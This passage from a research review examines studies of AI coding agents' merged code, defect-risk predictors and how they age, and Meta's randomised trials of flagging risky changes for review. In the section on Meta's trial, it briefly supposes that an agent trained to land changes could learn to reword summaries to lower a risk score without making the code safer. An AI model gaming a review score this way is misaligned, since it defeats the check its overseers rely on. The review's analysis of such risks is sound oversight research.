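Other studies track the code itself after it is merged. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) looked for later pull requests that directly fixed an earlier one within 30 days. It used a language model to identify real fixes among the candidates, and a manual check found that about 90% of those the model accepted were correct. It reports that a fix followed 3.68% of agents' pull requests and 2.34% of people's. Unlike the SZZ-style ratios, this count includes fixes made by agents, and here agents do worse than people.

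Xia (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked agents' and people's contributions in 182 repositories. Developers modified both at a similar rate overall, but agents' code needed more bug fixes and introduced more security weaknesses. Kraishan, by contrast, found that the five agents studied were, taken together, less likely than people to add code with a "security smell", a pattern such as a password written directly into the code.

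Xia also found that agents' code needed about 6% more maintenance for each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of a project's changes that nobody reviewed. Projects that skip review may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that review prevents the extra work, but it is a reason for caution about landing agents' changes automatically.

In *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,560 commits by each of five agents and 1,560 by people, all from pull requests that were later merged. They measured what happened to the code over three days, one week and three weeks. People's commits more often survived with every added line intact. Agents' commits had more churn, meaning that developers reworked more of the code in the files those commits touched. The differences were statistically significant but small.

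Part of the gap could come from size. The median pull request in the data changed about 60 lines when a person opened it and 376 when Claude Code did. If every line had an independent 1% chance of being edited later, a 60-line change would survive intact 55% of the time and a 376-line change only 2% of the time. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Codex's pull requests were about as large as people's, but its commits still survived intact less often than theirs.

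Popescu and colleagues also started from the first real commit in each pull request, to be sure the agent had written it. Some of the rework they measured may therefore have happened during review, before the code was merged.

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reported a more favourable result for agents. The study tracked each line added by 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 repositories until someone changed or deleted it, or until the end of 2025, and compared agents with people only within the same repository. By the end, developers had modified 28.0% of agents' lines and 34.5% of people's.

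At any given time, a line that had not yet been modified was about 17% less likely to be modified if an agent wrote it than if a person did (a hazard ratio of 0.83). Copilot and Codex accounted for the difference, while Devin's code was modified at about the same rate as people's. Claude Code and Cursor had too few requests to judge.

CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review and so has a commercial interest in the result, reports 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written pull requests as in human-written ones. An issue raised in review may not correspond to a defect in the merged code, because the reviewer may be wrong or the author may fix the problem before merging.

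### Why the studies disagree

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) lists nine choices researchers have to make when studying landed code, including how long to follow the code and whether to compare it across repositories or only within them. Several of these choices clearly matter to the results. The paper argues that readers can't yet tell whether the studies' findings about agents conflict or the studies only measure agents differently.

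How long lines of code survive and how often pull requests need fixes are different outcomes. Lines are often changed for reasons unrelated to defects. Rahman and colleagues used keywords in commit messages to sort the commits that modified agents' code by purpose, and only 35.6% were bug fixes, compared with 32.5% of the commits that modified people's code. Code can also survive because nobody uses it. Agents' lines can therefore last longer than people's while agents' pull requests need more fixes.

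Results also depend on how long a study follows the code. In the first 14 days, Rahman and colleagues found no difference between agent-written and human-written lines, with a hazard ratio of 1.01. After 90 days, the ratio was 0.65. Popescu and colleagues followed the code for only three weeks, before most of that difference could appear.

The result also depends on how much weight each change gets. Rahman and colleagues weighted every pull request equally because a few very large ones contributed a large share of the lines. When they instead weighted every line equally, the hazard ratio was 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.20), and the advantage of agents' code was no longer statistically significant.

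Developers also give agents a different mix of work from what they do themselves, and the mix varies by dataset. New features make up 43% of agents' pull requests in AIDev but only 29% of people's. In the commit archive, 55% of Claude Code's commits mention a bug fix, compared with 42% of people's commits in the same projects. Even for a single agent, Devin, features make up 45% of pull requests but 21% of direct commits. A lower revert rate could therefore mean that an agent writes better code or that it gets easier jobs. Rahman and colleagues compared agents and people on the same type of task in the same repository, and Copilot, Codex and the other assistants that work under a developer's supervision still did better. But the task types were broad, such as "fix" or "feature", so the comparison didn't account for how hard each task was.

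Mistakes about who wrote the code make the comparison even less reliable. Rahman and colleagues inspected 325 merged pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents. The agent had written all the substantive code in 67% of them, an agent and a person had both contributed in 22%, and a person had written everything in 6%. The rest were unclear. The human group is just as uncertain, since *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) notes that "human" only means nobody detected an agent. Khosravani and Mockus found Cursor's configuration file in 28,909 projects but no commits they could attribute to Cursor, so any code it wrote there would count as human. If agents' changes really failed 2% of the time and people's 4%, but undetected agents wrote a quarter of the "human" changes, the measured human rate would be 3.5% and the gap would look smaller than it is.

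Finally, most of these comparisons include only changes that maintainers accepted. In the Python projects that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied, maintainers merged about 85% of people's pull requests. For agents, the estimated chance of a merge ranged from 43% for Devin to 84% for Claude Code. Where maintainers reject more than half of an agent's pull requests, the defect rate of the merged ones is weak evidence of what would happen without review.

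The evidence doesn't support treating every agent-written change as high risk, at least after normal review, or treating every one as low risk. Agents often differ from each other as much as they differ from people, and nearly all the code in these studies dates from 2025, before today's models. An organisation would do better to score changes individually, if it can find a score that works on agent-written code.

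### Predicting review effort

In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which agent pull requests would take the most work to review. They used 33,707 pull requests from AIDev, all in repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes). They measured effort as the total number of reviews and comments, and labelled a pull request "high cost" if that number would have put it in the top fifth of the training data.

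The model was LightGBM, which is similar to XGBoost. It used only information available when an agent opens a pull request, such as the number of lines and files changed, the types of file, the length of the description, whether the description contains a plan, and which agent wrote it. If maintainers reviewed only the 20% of requests with the highest predicted effort, they would see 69% of the high-effort ones.

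The researchers tested the model in two ways. In one, they trained it on the earliest 80% of requests and tested it on the latest 20%, so the same repository could appear in both the training and test data. In the other, a repository-disjoint test, they tested it only on repositories that were not in the training data.

| Test | AUC, full model | AUC, size alone |
|---|---|---|
| Later requests, repositories can repeat | 0.96 | 0.93 |
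| Unseen repositories | 0.83 | 0.65 |

Unfamiliar repositories probably don't explain the whole fall from 0.96 to 0.83. Ranking requests by size alone takes no knowledge of any repository, yet it also did much worse in the second test (see the size-only column), so the requests in that test must have been harder to rank. The full model barely improved on size in the easier test, but its other features made a real difference in the harder one. The 0.83 is the better guide to how the model would do in a new project.

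Dao and colleagues don't say which test produced the 69%. If it came from the easier test, a new project should expect to catch fewer high-effort requests.

They also ran a leave-one-agent-out test, training on all the agents but one and testing on the one left out. They report that the AUC stayed above 0.95, which would mean the model works on agents it has never seen. But they don't give results for individual agents or say whether the repositories were also new. The result for Codex would be the most informative, because Codex opened 65% of the requests and gets a very different kind of review from the other agents.

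Maintainers merged 43% of Codex's pull requests within a minute, compared with 3% or less for Claude Code, Devin and Copilot. A pull request merged that quickly has no time to collect comments, so it counts as needing little review effort. But developers usually review Codex's work before they open the pull request, and GitHub doesn't record that effort. Some of the model's accuracy may therefore reflect how people use Codex rather than how hard the code is to check.

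Comment counts are also an awkward measure of human effort because a comment telling an agent to try again may take seconds to write, while a reviewer who reads 300 lines and approves them silently adds almost nothing to the count. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that about a quarter of the comments people wrote on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on people's own pull requests. It also found that agents wrote 72% of the review comments on agents' pull requests. Bots probably didn't distort the ranking much, though, since 99% of Dao and colleagues' labels stayed the same when they recalculated them without bot messages.

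The pull requests that took a lot of review effort but that the model missed were small, touched nothing that looked dangerous, and then stalled because the agent couldn't deal with a reviewer's more subjective feedback. Dao and colleagues call this "silent abandonment". Among requests of up to about 50 lines, the model's AUC was a very good 0.96, but high-effort requests were so rare that they made up only 3.5% of the ones it flagged. Flagging 20% of the 1,699 requests in that group would mean flagging about 340 to find 12 high-effort ones. Flagging the same number by size alone would find three.

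Those small, harmless-looking pull requests are also the ones an organisation would most like to merge automatically, but a model of review effort doesn't predict whether that is safe.

### Predicting acceptance

In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether maintainers would merge a pull request, using AIDev's human and agent requests together. Their models used only information available when a request is opened, such as its title, description, size, file types, time of day and repository popularity.

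The best model, a random forest, had an F1 score of 0.958. Maintainers merged 92% of the requests in the data, so always predicting "merged" would give an F1 score of 0.957. The model's AUC was 0.68, so it ranked requests somewhat better than chance. At its normal threshold, though, it predicted a merge for nearly every request. The published precision and recall imply that it correctly identified only about 4% of the requests that maintainers rejected.

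The results for effort were weak too. The features explained 20% of the variation in the number of review comments and 12% of the variation in the time to merge. Dao and colleagues report an AUC of 0.96, but their task was easier. They separated the fifth of agents' requests that took the most effort from the rest, many of which had merged within a minute. Pansuriya and colleagues tried to predict the actual number of comments, for people's requests as well as agents'. They conclude that effort depends heavily on things the change doesn't show, such as how busy the reviewers are.

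They also trained and tested models on agents' requests alone, on people's alone, and on equal numbers of both. Prediction errors were similar for the two groups, and agents' requests were slightly easier to classify. But they never trained a model on people's requests and tested it on agents', so the similar errors don't show that a model trained on one group would work on the other.

Even a model that predicts acceptance well could be relying more on attributes of the submitter than on the code. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) fitted statistical models to 40,214 AIDev pull requests using 64 features, and found that submitter attributes had the most influence on whether a request merged, for both agents' and people's requests. A rejection also doesn't usually mean that the code was bad. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite a manual study of 717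 agent pull requests in which only 36% of rejections happened because the agent failed at its task.

### Defect prediction on agent changes

No published study seems to have trained a defect predictor on human-written changes and tested it on agent-written ones. An organisation would most want to see that test before using an existing risk score to decide how much oversight agents' changes receive.

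The closest substitute comes from Rahman and colleagues, who trained models on files that agents had changed to predict whether anyone would modify those files again. They tested the models on repositories not used in training. A model that used the words in the code had an AUC of 0.70, while a much simpler one that used only the file's size and its number of changes in the previous three months had an AUC of 0.78.

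The researchers also checked whether the model that read the code could identify which lines would change. Developers later modified 37% of the lines it ranked in the top 10% of each file, compared with 40% when the longest lines were picked and 30% when lines were picked at random. As with the code models that ignored the direction of an edit, the predictions seem to depend more on the kind of file than on what the agent wrote. The outcome is any later modification, which includes new features and cleanup as well as bug fixes.

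A predictor trained on people's changes may need to be altered before it works well on agents' changes. Measures of the author's experience have no obvious meaning for an agent that has made thousands of changes across unrelated projects. Size may also relate differently to risk. Claude Code's pull requests are typically about six times as long as people's, but nearly half of them edit Markdown files, which usually contain documentation. A model that has learned to associate long changes with defects could flag many harmless ones for review and give a low risk score to a short change from Codex that contains a subtle mistake.

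The test would be fairly simple to set up. Researchers could train a predictor on people's changes, score later changes by both agents and people in the same repositories, and compare how many defective changes it catches in each group for the same amount of review. They would need to count fixes by both agents and people, and follow both groups of changes for the same length of time. They would also need better labels than SZZ provides, which agent-based tracing now makes practical. Until someone does this, a team that wants to use a risk score on its agents' changes will first have to test it on its own record of those changes.

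## Studies over time: how predictors age and what a model author changes

A team can test a risk score on its own agents' past changes, but the code, the tasks and the agent itself may be different by the time the team relies on the result. Several studies have followed predictors over years of human-written code, and they give some idea of how long such a test stays valid.

### Three kinds of shift

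Suppose a project gets two kinds of change, edits to configuration files and edits to a scheduler, and a predictor has learned that the configuration edits are safer. The figures below are invented.

| | Configuration edits as a share of all changes | Defective configuration edits | Defective scheduler edits | Defective changes overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At training | 90% | 1% | 10% | 1.9% |
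| The mix of changes alters | 50% | 1% | 10% | 5.5% |
| The base rate alters | 90% | 2% | 20% | 3.8% |
| The link between features and defects alters | 90% | 5% | 2% | 4.7% |

The mix of changes might shift because the team starts rewriting the scheduler. The predictor is still right about each kind of change, but a P60 threshold now has to let some scheduler edits through to reach 60%. As a result, 2.5% of the changes it lets through are defective, up from 1%.

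The base rate might change because the team cuts back its tests. The ranking would still hold, but every predicted probability would be half what it should be.

The link might change because the team moves its scheduling rules into the configuration files. The ranking itself would then be wrong, and a P20 threshold would let through only configuration edits, which would be defective slightly more often than the average change.

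Concept drift often means only a change in that link, but Cabral and Minku, in *Towards Reliable Online Just-in-time Software Defect Prediction*, use the term for all three shifts. They tracked one rule in a predictor for Apache Camel, an open source Java project. The rule flagged a change if it touched at least two directories, no more than ten people had edited its files, and its author had made fewer than about 680 earlier changes. Of the 119 changes that shaped the rule, 39% were defective, twice Camel's usual rate. The rule matched five new changes in one quarter and 200 two quarters later, but only 16.5% of those 200 were defective. Both the mix and the link had changed, and the predictor raised 167 false alarms that quarter.

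### How fast predictors lose accuracy

*Are Fix-Inducing Changes a Moving Target?* (McIntosh and Kamei, 2018), which later work on ageing often cites, covers 37,524 changes to two fast-moving projects, Qt (a toolkit for building user interfaces) and OpenStack (which runs cloud services). The study split each project's history into periods of three or six months, trained models on the earlier periods and tested them on the later ones. A year after training, the models' AUC was considerably worse, and so was their Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for defective, 0 for clean). McIntosh and Kamei recommend retraining on data from the last three months.

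Some of that loss came from bad labels. Rodríguez-Pérez, Nagappan and Robles (2020), in *Watch out for Extrinsic Bugs!*, read all 1,880 OpenStack bug reports in the dataset. They found 212 bugs with causes outside the project's history, such as a change in an external library, so no change to OpenStack had introduced them. Another 548 reports didn't describe bugs. With the 212 external bugs removed, quarterly models lost 8 to 19 AUC points in a year, compared with 3 to 34 points in the original data.

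Even 8 to 19 points overstates how fast the models aged, because the loss is measured from each model's AUC on the quarter it was trained on. These are the five quarterly models that the data can follow for a full year:

| Model trained on | AUC, same quarter | AUC, next quarter | AUC, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter 1 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Quarter 2 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Quarter 3 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
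| Quarter 4 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Quarter 5 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

Much of the drop from 0.81 to 0.71 would probably have happened even if the project had not changed, because any model does better on the data it was trained on. Over the next nine months, the models lost only three more points on average.

Some quarters were also harder to predict than others. All seven models trained before the eighth quarter did worst in that quarter and improved in the ninth. In the eighth quarter, the features that measure how widely a change spreads across the code accounted for 39% of a newly trained model's explanatory power, up from 11% or less in earlier quarters. The older models gave those features little weight. The share from size also varied, from 20% to 49%. A model trained in the fifth quarter, when size mattered most, overestimated the later importance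 of size by up to 29 percentage points.

In *Does chronology matter in JIT defect prediction?*, Jahanshahi, Jothimani and colleagues (2021) found no clear ageing in four slower-moving projects: Mozilla, PostgreSQL and two parts of the Eclipse programming environment. In one of the Eclipse projects, a model trained on data two and a half years old had an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.73 for one trained on the latest six months. The method doesn't seem to explain why these results differ from the original study's, because Jahanshahi and colleagues got the same result as the original when they reran it on Qt and OpenStack.

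In all four slow projects, models trained on the whole history performed better than models trained on the latest six months, by one or two AUC points, while recent data worked better for Qt and OpenStack. How fast a predictor ages therefore seems to depend on how fast the project changes. A codebase where agents merge thousands of changes a month is probably more like OpenStack than PostgreSQL.

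### Labels that arrive late

Retraining on the last three months of data requires knowing which of those changes were defective. Often nobody knows yet because of verification latency, the delay between making a change and learning whether it was defective. In the ten open source projects that Cabral and Minku studied, the median time from a defective change to its fix ranged from 29 days in Camel to 416 days in Spring Integration.

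A team therefore has to choose how long to wait before counting a change with no known defects as clean. Song and Minku, in *A Procedure to Continuously Evaluate Predictive Performance of Just-In-Time Software Defect Prediction*, point out that a short wait labels many defective changes as clean, while a long wait produces labels for code that may no longer be typical. They tested waits of 15 to 90 days on 13 projects. Waiting 90 days instead of 15 cut the proportion of mislabelled defective changes by 26% in the median project and by 71% in the worst affected one.

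These errors also distort a team's estimate of its predictor's accuracy. The estimates were usually close to the true accuracy but sometimes far off. The ranking of predictors seldom changed, so a team can trust a comparison between two predictors more than either one's measured accuracy.

Late labels can make drift look larger than it is. Changes are labelled clean after a fixed wait, but defective labels can take years to arrive, so the last labels for an old batch of changes are almost all defective. In Apache Tomcat, a web server, 117 of the 120 changes that shaped one rule were defective. Years later, the rule matched 111 new changes in a single quarter, and 95 of them were clean. Cabral and Minku take this as strong evidence that the link between features and defects had shifted. However, 105 of the last 107 labels the rule received were defective, which fits the pattern of late labels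 from an old batch. The original defect rate among matching changes was probably much lower than 117 in 120.

### Predictors that keep learning

An online predictor updates itself as each label arrives. *Oversampling Rate Boosting* (ORB), which Cabral, Minku and co-authors introduced in 2019, was the first online approach to change-level defect prediction, according to *IRJIT* (2022). It deals with class imbalance, the problem that a predictor trained mostly on clean changes tends to classify everything as clean. Because the share of defective changes varies over time, ORB monitors its recent predictions and trains more heavily on defective examples if it has been classifying too many changes as clean.

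Cabral and Minku compared ORB with three other online methods using the G-mean, the square root of the product of recall on defective changes and recall on clean ones. Flagging half of all changes at random would score 50 out of 100. ORB averaged 63 across the ten projects. A sliding-window method, which discards everything older than a few months, averaged 55 and ranked last. McIntosh and Kamei had recommended something close to this method. It seems to have failed because each window held too few labelled changes. Old patterns may also return, and a predictor that has discarded them must then learn them again.

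ORB's G-mean varied widely over time, with a standard deviation of 6 to 19 points depending on the project, so a predictor whose average looks acceptable over ten years can be close to useless for months. Adding training data from other projects may help. Cabral and Minku report that Tabassum and colleagues found online predictors trained on several projects did better throughout a project's life, not only at the start, when it has little data of its own.

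The newest online results come from *KG-Commit*, which tested three simple predictors on 11 Apache projects, comparing training them once with refitting them every 200 commits. Macro-F1 was four to five points higher with refitting. AUC rose by one or two points for two predictors and fell by more than two for the third. Refitting therefore seems to have helped mainly with setting the threshold, and less with ranking the changes. KG-Commit's own threshold, reset every 150 commits, ended at 0.25 on one project and 0.75 on another. An organisation that uses percentile thresholds depends on the ranking, so it should expect a smaller benefit from refitting. The comparison is rough because the two tests covered different stretches of each project's history.

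KG-Commit's accuracy barely changed when labels came later, but the tested delays were short. The standard delay was 50 commits, or about ten days in Camel, and the longest was 200 commits, or about 41 days in Camel. By comparison, the median time to fix a defect in Tomcat is 201 days.

A predictor that could detect when a change is unlike anything in its training data could send that change to a person. *AI-Driven Just-in-time Software Defect Prediction* (Zhao, 2026) lists concept drift and the lack of such uncertainty estimates among the field's main limitations. The dissertation offers an incremental learning method, DeepICP, that tracks the order of changes and the relations between them. It also includes a method for measuring uncertainty, but uses it to select good examples for datasets of security fixes. Zhao also found that predictors' failures cluster in particular types of defect.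 If a new coding model makes more of those errors, a predictor could therefore miss them even though its average accuracy looks fine.

### When the author is a model

The experience measures in change-level prediction assume that people make fewer mistakes with practice. The evidence for this was mixed even for people. *An Empirical Study on Developer Related Factors Characterizing Fix-Inducing Commits* found that in five Java projects, the commits that introduced bugs came from more experienced developers, who also made the more complex changes.

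The count of earlier changes is even less informative for an agent. At 50 changes a day, an agent's account would pass the Camel rule's limit of about 680 changes within two weeks. The rule would then stop flagging its work, though the model behind the account might be the same as on the first day. When a new model replaces it, the account keeps its count even though the new model has never changed the code.

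Dropping the author's experience from the model may make little difference, since in OpenStack it never accounted for more than 2% of a quarterly model's explanatory power. The history measures are more of a problem because they describe the files as well as the author. If one agent account makes most of the edits, the number of developers per file stops growing and the time since the last edit shrinks to hours, whether or not the code has become riskier.

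People usually join and leave a team a few at a time, so the mix of authors changes slowly. A model release can replace the author of every agent-written change on the same day. Suppose agents write 60% of an organisation's changes, and the new model submits its work in smaller pieces than the old one did. The predictor gives smaller changes lower risk scores, so under a fixed threshold, more of them land without review. Under a percentile threshold, the total landing without review stays the same, but more of those changes come from agents and fewer from people. This can happen even if the model's training doesn't reward low scores.

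A new release of the coding model can also change the link between features and defects. For example, the old model may have made most of its mistakes in long changes, while the new one makes fewer mistakes, but mostly in short changes. The base rate of defects would then fall, but the predictor would rank changes by risk less accurately.

A model is also likely to repeat its errors. If it treats a timeout in milliseconds as seconds, it can make that mistake in every repository it touches, while an engineer would make it only in the few places they work. The model's faulty changes look alike, so the predictor is likely to give them similar scores, and if those scores are low, all of the changes land.

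Evidence about a model may arrive only after the team has stopped using it. Suppose a team uses a model for 120 days and the model lands changes at a steady rate. If the time to find a defect follows an exponential distribution with a median of 90 days, the team will have found only about 35% of the model's defects by the time it retires the model. Halfway through, when the information would be more useful, it will have found about 20% of the defects landed so far. The share found by retirement would be 67% with Camel's median of 29 days and 9% with Spring Integration's median.

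### What a clean record proves

An organisation might rely less on the predictor and more on an agent's record. If an agent has landed 300 changes without an incident, it seems reasonable to trust its next one.

A record with no incidents only limits how high the incident rate is likely to be. If each change independently has a probability *p* of causing an incident, the chance of no incidents in *n* changes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the *p* that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so this rate is about 3/*n*.

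A record of 300 changes without an incident therefore supports only the claim that an agent's incident rate is below 1%. An agent with the same rate as Meta's 2023 test data, one incident per 600 changes, would have a 60% chance of producing such a record, and an agent with three times that rate would still have a 22% chance. It would take about 1,800 changes without an incident to show that an agent's rate is no worse than Meta's average, and about 7,800 to show that it is as low as the rate for the half of changes that Meta's best model ranked safest, which was one incident per 2,600 changes.

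Correlated errors weaken the evidence further. Suppose the 300 changes came in ten batches of 30, each batch applying the same kind of edit across many files. Survey statisticians adjust for this by dividing the sample size *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the batch size and *ρ* is the correlation between outcomes in the same batch. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 300 changes count as about 77 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 4%. If each batch succeeds or fails as a whole, there are only ten independent trials, and the bound rises to 26%.

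Faults take time to surface (verification latency), so a recent record looks cleaner than it is. If half of all faults take more than 90 days to surface, 300 clean changes that landed 90 days ago support a fault rate below 2%, not below 1%. Incidents may surface faster than ordinary defects, so the right correction depends on the organisation's own data. A shorter record, like the 60-day one in Meta's RADAR, leaves less time for slow faults to appear and can combine the work of two models if a new one is released during that period. If people reviewed the changes, the record measures how often the agent and its reviewers failed together, which may be much less often than the agent would fail alone.

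### Keeping a predictor up to date

Retraining an aging predictor helps on human-written code, though discarding old data can do more harm than good. As a compromise, Jahanshahi and colleagues trained on all changes from the latest period and progressively smaller samples from earlier periods. This improved the Brier score but made no clear difference to AUC.

Retraining is least useful just after a model release, when all the labelled agent changes come from earlier models. Dao and colleagues recommend monitoring and periodic retraining for predictors of agents' pull requests but didn't test either. Their leave-one-agent-out test was of review effort predictions, which can stay accurate even when the relationship between features and defects changes, so it doesn't show whether a defect predictor would stay accurate on a new model's changes.

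Failed tests, rollbacks during a staged rollout and early reverts could shorten the wait, because they can all arrive within days. But in Song and Minku's results, many defective changes still looked clean at 15 days. A predictor trained on such early labels would learn to recognise faults that show up quickly and could miss the slow ones. Dao and colleagues have already used one fast signal, comment counts, on agent-written changes, but these counts don't measure harm.

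Cabral and Minku's own remedy, Prediction-Based Sampling Adjustment, detects problems without new labels by tracking the share of recent changes that the predictor flags as defective. If the share rises above a set range, the method treats this as predictor error and retrains the predictor on recent unlabelled changes, treating them as clean. If the share falls below the range, the method retrains the predictor on known defective changes. Predictions became significantly more stable in all ten projects, and average accuracy was as good as before or better.

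This worked because, in the shifts Cabral and Minku observed, changes that used to be risky had become safe. A model release could have the opposite effect. If the new model produced more defects, a correct predictor would flag more changes, and the method would then train it to treat those changes as clean. When predicted risk suddenly rises on agent-written code, human review should increase until someone knows the cause.

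Before switching coding models, an organisation could give the old and new models the same few hundred past tasks and compare the predictor's risk scores for the resulting changes. A large difference would show that the existing thresholds need checking. Similar scores would not prove that the new model is equally safe, because more of its mistakes could be in changes that the predictor ranks as low risk.

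The most cautious remedy is to reset trust at each release, treating the new model as an author with no record. The studies of human-written code couldn't test this, because a human team has no equivalent of a model release. Rebuilding a record would also be slow. An agent that lands 20 changes a day needs 90 days to reach 1,800, and faults in the last of those changes would still need time to surface. If a new model arrives every four months, the agent would spend most of its time without an established record.

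Reading a random sample of the new model's changes would give an answer sooner, since defects are far more common than incidents. If 10% of the old model's changes had a defect that reviewers could recognise, a sample of 300 would contain about 30 such changes. If the new model's rate were 20%, a sample of the same size would contain about 60, a difference too large to attribute to chance unless the defects were strongly clustered. Reviewers could detect that difference in the first weeks after a release, but they would have to read low-scoring changes as well as high-scoring ones.

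## Randomised trials: whether flagging a risky change improves its review

Better predictions reduce harm only if someone acts on them and the action works. Backtests can't show whether that happens, so Meta ran two randomised trials, which Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues (2026) describe in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*. They knew of no earlier industrial study that had rigorously tested whether extra attention to risky changes improves their review.

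### Meta's Risky Diff Reviewer

The first trial ran for five weeks and covered 15,794 changes, all in the top 5% by Diff Risk Score, a language model's estimate of how likely a change is to cause an incident. Meta randomly assigned 7,981 of them to normal review and 7,813 to a workflow called Risky Diff Reviewer, which works like this:

1. When a change scores above the 95th percentile, the review tool shows a warning and highlights the lines that look risky.
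2. The tool adds a reviewer, chosen for knowledge of the files and recent work with the author. The author or another reviewer can pass the job to someone else if they give a reason.
3. The author can clear the warning in two ways. One is to get approval from the added reviewer or another highly recommended one. The other is to add a plan for undoing the change safely, such as a switch that turns the new code off.
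4. If the author tries to land the change without doing either, a dialog box appears. The author can bypass it by giving a reason, such as an urgent fix, and the tool logs the bypass.

Authors can also revise the change until its score falls below the threshold, so that it no longer needs the extra reviewer.

| Measure | Risky Diff Reviewer compared with normal review |
|---|---|
| Changes whose final version scored below the high-risk threshold | +9.56% |
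| Changes abandoned by their authors | +13.09% |
| Versions per change | +4.89% |
| Comments | +6.18% |
| Comments of 200 characters or more | +9% |
| People commenting | +5.63% |
| Reviewers' years at Meta | +2.21% |
| Rejections | No significant difference |
| Time reviewers spent viewing the change | +0.97% |
| Time from submission to landing | +0.45% |

These are relative increases, and Paraspatki and colleagues don't publish the underlying rates. Their p-values allow a rough estimate, assuming an ordinary comparison of two proportions. Abandonment probably rose by about one percentage point, from around 9% of changes. The share ending below the threshold must have risen by at least 1.7 points, from at least 18%.

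The paper's abstract calls the 0.45% an increase in reviewing time, but it covers all the time between submission and landing, including tests and revisions. The time reviewers spent looking at the code rose by 0.97%, which is surprisingly little for a workflow that adds a reviewer. The added reviewer may have looked only briefly, or the others may have looked less. Paraspatki and colleagues describe the bypass rate as low but give no figure.

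The researchers interpret the extra abandonments as a sign that authors became more careful. Some may have, but others may have dropped useful work or resubmitted it as a new change, which would get a new score and a new random assignment.

### Why a lower score may not mean fewer incidents

A lower final score could mean that the author fixed something, or it could come from repeated scoring. Suppose a change sits just above the threshold, and each trivial revision has a 10% chance of moving it below. Three such revisions would clear the warning 27% of the time, though the code would be no safer. The workflow produced more revisions and gave authors a reason to stop once the warning disappeared.

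Better wording in the summary or test plan might also lower the risk score without any change to the code. An agent trained to land changes would have more opportunity to learn this than an engineer in a five-week trial.

An increase in comments is also weak evidence of better review, since reviewers comment on unclear variable names as well as serious faults. Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge that none of their measures shows whether the workflow prevented incidents, and leave longer-term outcomes to future work.

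The trial was probably too small to answer that question anyway. In the 2023 backtest, the 5% of changes that the best model rated riskiest caused about one incident per 113 changes. At that rate, each group in the trial would have had about 70 incidents, and a difference of a dozen could easily be due to chance. The trial could have reliably detected only a drop in incidents of about 40% or more. Detecting a 10% drop would take around 170,000 risky changes in each group.

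The trial also can't separate the effects of the workflow's parts. Paraspatki and colleagues describe the treatment as the added reviewer and the dialog box, but don't make clear whether authors in the control group also saw the warning. In an earlier Meta trial, reported in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023), naming an individual reviewer cut time in review by 11.6%, probably because people feel less responsible for a review assigned to a whole team. Naming a person can therefore affect a review even without a risk score.

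Meta also didn't try the workflow on ordinary changes. An extra reviewer might have produced as many additional comments on a random 5% of changes as on the riskiest 5%. To find out whether extra reviewers help most on the changes with the highest risk scores, Meta would have to add them to changes at several levels of risk and compare the benefits.

### Choosing a better reviewer

Engineers complained that the workflow often picked the wrong person. Meta's existing recommender predicted who would take any action on a change, so it favoured people who were available and often assigned. Paraspatki and colleagues trained a new recommender to predict a weighted score for each candidate. The largest weights were 35% for the time the candidate had spent looking at the author's changes and 25% for experience with the files.

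The second trial compared the two recommenders for two weeks on 5,372 changes in the top 2.5% by risk. Reviewers picked by the new recommender made 9.94% more comments and accepted 7.77% more changes than those picked by the old one. Reviewers as a whole spent 10.79% longer looking at the changes, but this result could be due to chance, because its p-value was 0.04 and the trial tested a dozen measures.

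Neither the total number of comments nor the share of changes ending below the high-risk threshold rose significantly. The new recommender may therefore have shifted some of the discussion to the recommended reviewer without making the review more thorough.

Acceptance is also an odd measure of success for a safety check. It shows that the recommended person took part, but it counts approval of a faulty change the same as approval of a sound one. The new recommender tends to suggest people who already follow the author's work. They know the context but may share the author's assumptions.

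### Google's earlier warnings

Google had tried a simpler kind of flag more than a decade earlier. Its tool ranked files by their history of bug fixes, giving recent fixes more weight. Reviewers saw a warning on files identified as hot spots, according to *What's the problem?* (2011), a repost of Google's announcement. Google hoped they would spend more time on those files or hand the review to someone more experienced.

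In *Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?*, Lewis, Lin and colleagues (2013) compared developers' behaviour before and after Google deployed a bug prediction tool and found no identifiable change. The study had no randomised control group.

In interviews before the rollout, developers said they wanted predictions that focused on current problems, had an obvious reason and suggested something they could do. Peters (2013), in a review with the same title as the study, notes that the tool met the first two requirements but not the third. A developer who learns that a file has had many bugs still has to edit it.

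Meta's workflow gives the author something to do, which may be why it changed behaviour and Google's warning did not. It also flags individual changes, while Google's tool put the same warning on every edit to a file, however harmless. But the companies measured different things, so it isn't possible to tell from this comparison which feature mattered.

Boyter (2015) quotes one of the Google researchers as saying that bug prediction would probably be most useful in automated tools, for example to run the tests most likely to fail first. Using a score to land changes automatically is another such use. The benefit of sending a change to a person still depends on what that person does with it.

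### How many faults reviewers find

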